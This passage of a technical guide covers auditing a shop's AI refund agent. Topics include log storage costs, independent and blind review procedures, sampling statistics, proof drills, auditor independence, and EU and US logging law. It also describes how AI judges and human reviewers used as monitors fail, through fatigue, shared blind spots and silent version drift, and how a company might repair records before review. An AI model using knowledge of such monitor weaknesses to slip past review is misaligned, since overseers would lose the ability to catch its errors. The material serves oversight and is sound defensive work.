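This estimate for the refund agent uses the same call sizes as the earlier cost estimate, with 3,000 tokens in and 300 out:

| Part of the record | Assumption | Size per request |
|---|---|---|
| Model calls | 3 calls, 4 bytes per token | 40 KB |
| Other entries | 9 entries of 1 KB | 9 KB |
| Hashes and signatures | 12 entries, about 100 bytes each | 1 KB |
| Photos | Half of customers send one of 2 MB | 1,000 KB |

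A request without photos takes about 50 kilobytes, half the 100 assumed earlier. The original shop would need 0.6 gigabytes a year for text, or about 13 with photos. The larger shop would need about 9 gigabytes, or 192 with photos. At an assumed price of 2.5 cents per gigabyte a month, storing three copies of the larger shop's yearly log with photos would cost about $14 a month.

Storing repeated text only once would save some space. If 2,500 of the 3,000 input tokens are the same in every call, the text for each request falls from 50 kilobytes to about 20. Photos would still make up most of the total. The shop could shrink them, but then a live rerun would use different images from the ones the model originally received.

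## Independent review of the log and the rules

Suppose the shop cuts its time limit for claims from 30 days to 14. The proposer gives fraud as the reason, a second person signs, and the new bundle's hash goes on the approved list. A reviewer then reads 50 January claims that would be refused under the new limit. Of these, 41 are for Christmas presents bought early and opened late, and all 41 have low fraud scores. The log and the approval record show what changed and who agreed to it, but not whether the change should have been made. The people who made the change are badly placed to judge that because they have already decided it was a good idea.

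### Kinds of reviewer

| Reviewer | Independence | Access | Skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second engineer | Low: has the same manager and deadlines | Everything the shop holds | Knows the harness, but may share its author's assumptions |
| Internal audit team | Moderate: reports to someone else, but the shop still pays its wages | The shop's records, on request | Good at checking controls, may need help to run a replay |
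| Outside auditor | Higher, unless it depends on the shop's fees | Whatever the contract allows | Varies, and few firms know agents well |
| Regulator | Highest | Whatever the law lets it demand | Knows the law, may lack engineers |

A second engineer is the cheapest and quickest of these, and is usually enough for approving a change before release. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue in *Frontier AI Auditing* that even an internal audit team isn't independent enough to give outsiders credible assurance by itself. They are writing about companies that build the most advanced models, and several of them work for organisations that assess such companies or promote audits. Their point also applies to the shop. An internal team can warn managers about a forgotten $500 limit, but a customer who is suing the shop has little reason to trust the team's report.

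Brundage and colleagues define four levels of assurance. At the lowest level, an auditor works for a few weeks and relies heavily on what the company says. At the next level, the auditor works for months, relies mainly on direct evidence, and checks that the system under review is the one in use, which can expose some unannounced changes. Their very rough cost estimates are $300,000 to $600,000 for the lowest level and $1 million or more for the next. The top two levels, which would detect most deliberate concealment, aren't yet feasible. The shop needs a much smaller review. Reading 300 decision records at five minutes each takes 25 hours.

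### The review procedure

1. The reviewer writes down the questions and what will count as a failure before seeing any results.
2. The shop hands over the current root hash of its log. Only then does the reviewer pick the cases, so the shop can't repair the chosen records unnoticed.
3. The reviewer draws cases at random from the payment company's statement and the incoming messages as well as the log, in case some decisions never reached the log.
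4. The shop provides the records, the rule bundles, the approvals and a way to run replays that its own staff can't watch or influence.
5. The reviewer reproduces the logged outcomes, then runs the same cases on the old and new versions.
6. The reviewer reads the flipped cases without knowing which version is new.
7. The shop may correct factual errors in the draft, and the final report includes its objections.

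A reviewer who knows which version is new may assume it is an improvement, or may look harder for faults in it. To prevent this, someone else labels the two outcomes A and B, in a random order for each case, and removes dates and version names. Afterwards, the reviewer guesses which outcomes came from the new version. If the guesses are right much more than half the time, the labels didn't hide the version.

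The new system prompt in the earlier example flipped 52 of 2,000 cases and raised the payment rate. If a blind reviewer finds that the written returns policy supports the old outcome in 36 of the flipped cases and the new one in 16, the same test as before gives 20²/52 ≈ 7.7 and a *p*-value of about 0.006. This would suggest that the agent had become worse at following the policy, as well as more generous, as the flip counts showed.

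Cases that the reviewer can't replay belong in the report too. Suppose that of 300 cases, 285 reproduce, 9 lack text that customers asked the shop to delete, 4 need a classifier that the vendor has withdrawn, and 2 fail for no known reason. "All 285 replayed cases matched" would be true but misleading, because up to 15 of the 300, or 5%, could be defective. The reviewer can still re-evaluate the rules on most of the 9 cases with deleted text. The 2 unexplained ones should count as failures. Similarly, Brundage and colleagues recommend that an auditor draw an unfavourable conclusion when a company refuses access without a good reason, as financial auditing standards already provide.

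### How many cases to read

If a share *p* of the records is defective, the chance that *n* random records include at least one defective record is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

With *p* = 1% and *n* = 300, this is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%. The sample size needed for 95% is roughly 3 divided by *p*:

| Share of records that are defective | Records needed for a 95% chance of finding one |
|---|---|
| 5% | 59 |
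| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

The formula assumes a very large log. If the reviewer takes 300 of January's 1,000 records and 10 are defective, the chance of finding at least one rises to about 97%. If only three are defective, the sample will include none of them about a third of the time. So the reviewer should also read some high-risk cases, such as every decision made under an emergency edit and every refund above $1,000, and count them separately.

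### Proof drills

A much smaller test is the proof drill, which Kostakis Bouzoukas, a technology manager, proposed in The Regulatory Review's *Effective AI Oversight Through Proof Drills* in March 2026. An examiner names one recent case, and the organisation has a limited time to produce a file that an independent reviewer can follow from start to finish. Bouzoukas suggests 72 hours as a starting point for some kinds of work. The file has four parts:

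| Part of the file | For the lamp refund |
|---|---|
| What happened | The customer's message, the blocked $195 refund, the $180 payment and the time of each |
| The system in force | The reported model, fraud-11, the bundle hash and the approval of 11 December |
| What the decision relied on | Order 77102, the returns policy and the note about a broken vase, with the origin of each |
| Who was accountable, and what followed | The named owner, the checks made, January's monitoring figures and any later changes, with reasons and approvals |

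If the organisation can't produce the file, Bouzoukas treats this as a sign of weak controls, not proof of wrongdoing. Someone takes charge of fixing the gap, and the organisation repeats the drill.

A single case is enough to expose a fault that affects every record, such as a log that never stored prompts, but it is likely to miss rarer faults. Twelve monthly drills on random cases would have a 93% chance of catching a fault that affects 20% of records, but only an 11% chance of catching one that affects 1%. The proposal requires only records, so the shop should also add a recorded replay to each drill to check that the file is complete.

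### The Auditability Card

In *Auditable Agents*, Nian and colleagues propose a one-page disclosure called the Auditability Card. Its first five questions follow the five dimensions described earlier, and the sixth asks what happens when logs are missing. The refund shop might answer like this:

| Question | The shop's answer |
|---|---|
| Which actions does the system record? | Lookups, fraud scores, rule checks and payment attempts |
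| Which phases does the record cover? | Retries, blocked attempts and approvals, but not what staff do with a case after they receive it |
| Which rules can a program check? | The amount limit, fraud threshold and time limit, but not "treat customers politely" |
| How far can it trace responsibility? | To the model, the rule and the approver, but not to whoever retrained the vendor's classifier |
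| What protects the record? | A signed hash chain, with a copy of the latest hash sent outside every night |
| What if logs are missing? | Payments stop. The bank statement shows past payments, but nothing can restore a lost score |

The card is useful for its admissions, which give a reviewer a list of places to look. Because the shop is describing itself, the reviewer should still test each answer on real cases. The card also sets no pass mark. Nian and colleagues say that how complete a record must be depends on the deployment, but they offer no method for deciding what is complete enough.

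### Payment and secrecy

An auditor paid by the shop has a reason to keep the shop happy. Brundage and colleagues warn of "rubber stamping", which they say occurred in financial auditing before the 2008 crisis, when auditors competed for contracts from the companies they checked. A fee that doesn't depend on the findings helps, but the auditor may still want next year's contract. Some rules for audit firms treat a client as a threat to independence once it supplies about 10% or 15% of the firm's fees.

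Insurers or regulators could pay instead, or the money could come from an industry-wide levy. Brundage and colleagues favour more research on these options but don't recommend any of them, because there is little evidence on how well they work. Insurers look promising because they lose money when they misjudge a risk. For the refund agent, though, an insurer that covers fraud losses would care about wrongful payments and have little reason to worry about wrongful refusals.

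Secrecy is harder for the shop to solve. Its fraud vendor may refuse to show anyone the classifier, since a fraudster who knew how it worked could evade it. The reviewer can still check the scores without seeing the weights if the vendor keeps each old version and re-scores logged inputs on request. The reviewer can mix these inputs with ordinary traffic to make it harder for the vendor to recognise and prepare for the test.

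According to Brundage and colleagues, outside reviewers of large AI companies usually work under confidential contracts that they negotiate one by one, and those who want access to the next model may feel pressure to soften criticism. Seven of the nine providers that Abraham and Bucknall scored publish numerical safety results, but outsiders can't match these to the model in use. Abraham and Bucknall propose legal protection for benchmarking in the public interest.

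Companies reply that some of this information is too dangerous or too valuable to release. Brundage and colleagues agree, but say auditors can work on company premises, on monitored computers or inside a sealed computing environment. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried a sealed environment, but only with small systems that weren't in public use. In a more modest arrangement that already works, the evaluator METR read the unredacted version of a company's safety document and reported publicly on whether the redactions were reasonable. The shop's vendor could let one outside expert do the same.

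### Reviewer fatigue

The 95% figure assumes that the reviewer recognises every defective record. A reviewer who has just read two hundred correct refunds will probably read the next one less carefully. If the reviewer notices only half of the defects, a 1% defect rate is effectively 0.5%, and the chance of finding at least one defect in 300 records falls from 95% to 78%.

The shop can measure how many faults the reviewer catches by having someone else add 20 records with known faults to the sample, such as a $350 payment with no approval. If the reviewer catches 18, the catch rate is about 90%. If most of the misses come late in the day, shorter sessions would help. The shop has to remove the planted records from the final counts.

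Having software compare the hashes and re-evaluate the rules also reduces the reviewer's work to the flips, the failures and the cases that need judgment.

### AI reviewers

An AI reviewer could read every record without getting tired. But much of the recent evidence about language models that grade outputs, which researchers call judges, is discouraging.

Many reports give the share of cases in which a judge agrees with people, but that number can flatter it. If 95% of refund decisions are sound, a judge that always answers "sound" agrees with a perfect human reviewer 95% of the time and finds nothing. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

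κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ is the agreement expected by chance. κ is 1 when agreement is perfect, and 0 for the judge that always answers "sound", because *p*ₒ and *p*ₑ are then both 0.95.

Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 AI judges from nine providers in about 541,000 judgments. On MT-Bench, where people had picked the better of two answers or called a tie, Gemini 3.1 Pro agreed with them 85% of the time, but its κ, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.51. Chance probably doesn't explain the whole gap. People's choices were spread fairly evenly over the three options, which would make chance agreement about a third and κ about 0.77. The 85% leaves out cases that people called a tie, and judges may do badly on those.

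The same experiments also provide the best evidence against the criticism. On JudgeBench, where answers are objectively right or wrong, Gemini 3.1 Pro had a κ of 0.84 and Claude Opus 4.6 had 0.88, while several older or cheaper models scored about 0.3. A strong judge is therefore better suited to checking whether the 30-day limit applied than to deciding whether a refusal was reasonable. Norman and colleagues also found almost no preference for longer answers in any of the 21 judges, so the old complaint about that bias is now much weaker.

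A judge's consistency is weak evidence of its quality. Two of the judges, Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, gave nearly the same verdicts when asked again but clearly favoured answers in one position. The shop can reduce this bias by showing the judge each pair of outcomes in both orders.

An AI judge's agreement with humans also depends on which humans it is compared with. Narayanan (2026), in *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, compared one judge with experts and crowdworkers who had rated the same 1,600 summaries. The judge's scores correlated at 0.43 to 0.61 with the experts' scores but only 0.03 to 0.07 with the crowdworkers'. *What Users Leave Unsaid* (2026) reports a higher correlation, 0.82, between its judge and four human annotators on a different task, but those annotators were rating the judge's verdicts, which may have drawn them towards agreement. Before the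 shop relies on an AI reviewer, it should compare the reviewer's verdicts with those of its own experienced staff, who should decide without seeing the AI's.

### Shared blind spots

A judge may make the same errors as the agent and so miss them. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) warns of this risk when both models come from one family, because they probably learned from similar data. Using another company's model may not remove the risk. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that language models and a different kind of judge, built specifically to make decisions, tended to make the same mistakes. More expensive versions did too. The cause is unclear, and some of the overlap may come from cases where the human raters disagreed.

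A second AI reviewer is much less useful if it tends to miss the same defects as the first. Suppose two reviewers each miss 20% of defects. If their errors are independent, both miss the same defect 4% of the time. This rises to 12% if their errors have a correlation of 0.5, and to 20% if they always miss the same defects. A person should therefore still review a sample of the cases that both reviewers passed.

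### When the AI reviewer drifts

The model used as a judge can also change. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) examined essay grading across five model version changes. Each one altered how severely the judge graded, with no consistent direction. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026), replacing Mistral-Small 3.1 with 3.2 changed 59% of the proposals that a pipeline selected, and the new judge gave 93% of all proposals the same score. If a shop's AI reviewer changed like this, the agent could seem to get worse overnight without having changed.

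Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, offers a way to tell the two apart. People label a fixed set of anchor cases, and the judge re-scores one of them at regular intervals. The cases and labels never change, so only a change in the judge can shift the average gap between its scores and the human ones. A program then bets on whether the gap has moved. It starts with $1 and after each anchor multiplies its money by

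1 + λ(*q* − *g*)

where *g* is the latest gap, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, *q* is the average gap at the start, and λ is the size of the bet. A second bet with the sign reversed covers movement in the other direction. If the judge hasn't changed, the bets only break even on average, so each has at most a 1 in 40 chance of ever reaching $40. An alarm at $40 therefore keeps the total risk of a false alarm to 5%, however often someone looks.

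The method detected a switch from Gemini 3.1 Pro to Gemini 3.5 Flash in all 60 runs. When a stricter prompt lowered the judge's scores, it correctly attributed the drop to the judge in 110 of 120 runs. A common alternative, which repeats an ordinary significance test after each new score, raised false alarms in 75% of runs where nothing had changed. Replacing one Gemini model with another is a bigger change than many silent updates, so smaller updates may take longer to detect. Still, the shop could easily keep 50 old refunds with agreed human verdicts for this purpose.

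The shop can also correct for a judge's known errors, an approach that *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) develops. In its simplest form, if the judge flags a share *f* of records, catches a share *s* of real defects and wrongly flags a share *w* of sound records, the true defect rate is about

(*f* − *w*) / (*s* − *w*)

With *f* = 6%, *s* = 80% and *w* = 4%, this gives 2.6%. The correction improves the estimate for the whole log but doesn't identify which flagged records are defective. It also stops working when a new version changes *s* or *w*.

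An AI reviewer needs its own decision records. As with the agent's decisions, these records should mark any verdict that the software filled in by default. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) lists such verdicts among the things to check.

### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act has the most direct rules on AI logs, but they cover only systems it classes as high-risk. These include systems for hiring and credit scoring, but probably not a refund agent.

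The European Commission's *Article 12* requires a high-risk system to be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The log must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, and monitor the system in use. The article doesn't mention replay, and it sets minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces from a distance. That log must include the times of each use, the database searched, the input behind each match and the people who verified the result. It can omit inputs that produced no match, which would prevent anyone from rerunning those searches to see whether a new version would have found one.

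Article 19 requires the system's provider to keep the logs for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise, as the Future of Life Institute's copy of the Act shows. Article 26(6) sets the same minimum for organisations that use the system, according to the appliedAI Institute. Six months is short for detecting slow drift, because a company that deleted its logs after six months couldn't compare this January's decisions with last January's.

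These duties don't apply yet. The original Act set 2 August 2026 as the start for most high-risk systems, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed it, partly because technical standards were late. The new dates are:

| Type of system | Logging duties apply from |
|---|---|
| High-risk uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk systems covered by the product laws in Annex I, such as those for medical devices | 2 August 2028 |

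Systems on the market by then are exempt until their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. The amendment did not change the logging articles.

Companies that supply a model or other component for a high-risk system must agree in writing to give the system's provider the information and technical access it needs to comply, and can now be fined if they don't. This gives the provider a right to access, but an outside reviewer would still need the provider's cooperation. The European Commission's AI Office can now also impose daily penalties on companies under its supervision that refuse an inspection.

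Finance has much older record-keeping rules. Under Rule 17a-4 of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, brokers must keep daily records of trades for six years and business communications for three. Since a 2022 amendment, they can either use storage that nobody can overwrite or keep an audit trail from which they can re-create any record that someone changes or deletes. Re-creating a record only means restoring the original document, so a broker whose agent placed a trade would have to produce the order but wouldn't have to produce the model that generated it or rerun the decision. In the EU, banks that provide high-risk AI systems must keep the systems' logs as part of the records they keep under financial services law.

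Neither the AI Act's logging articles nor Rule 17a-4 requires replay. A shop that wants its reviewers to be able to rerun decisions has to arrange this itself, mainly through contracts that require the model provider to give notice before withdrawing a version and the fraud vendor to keep old classifiers available for re-scoring.
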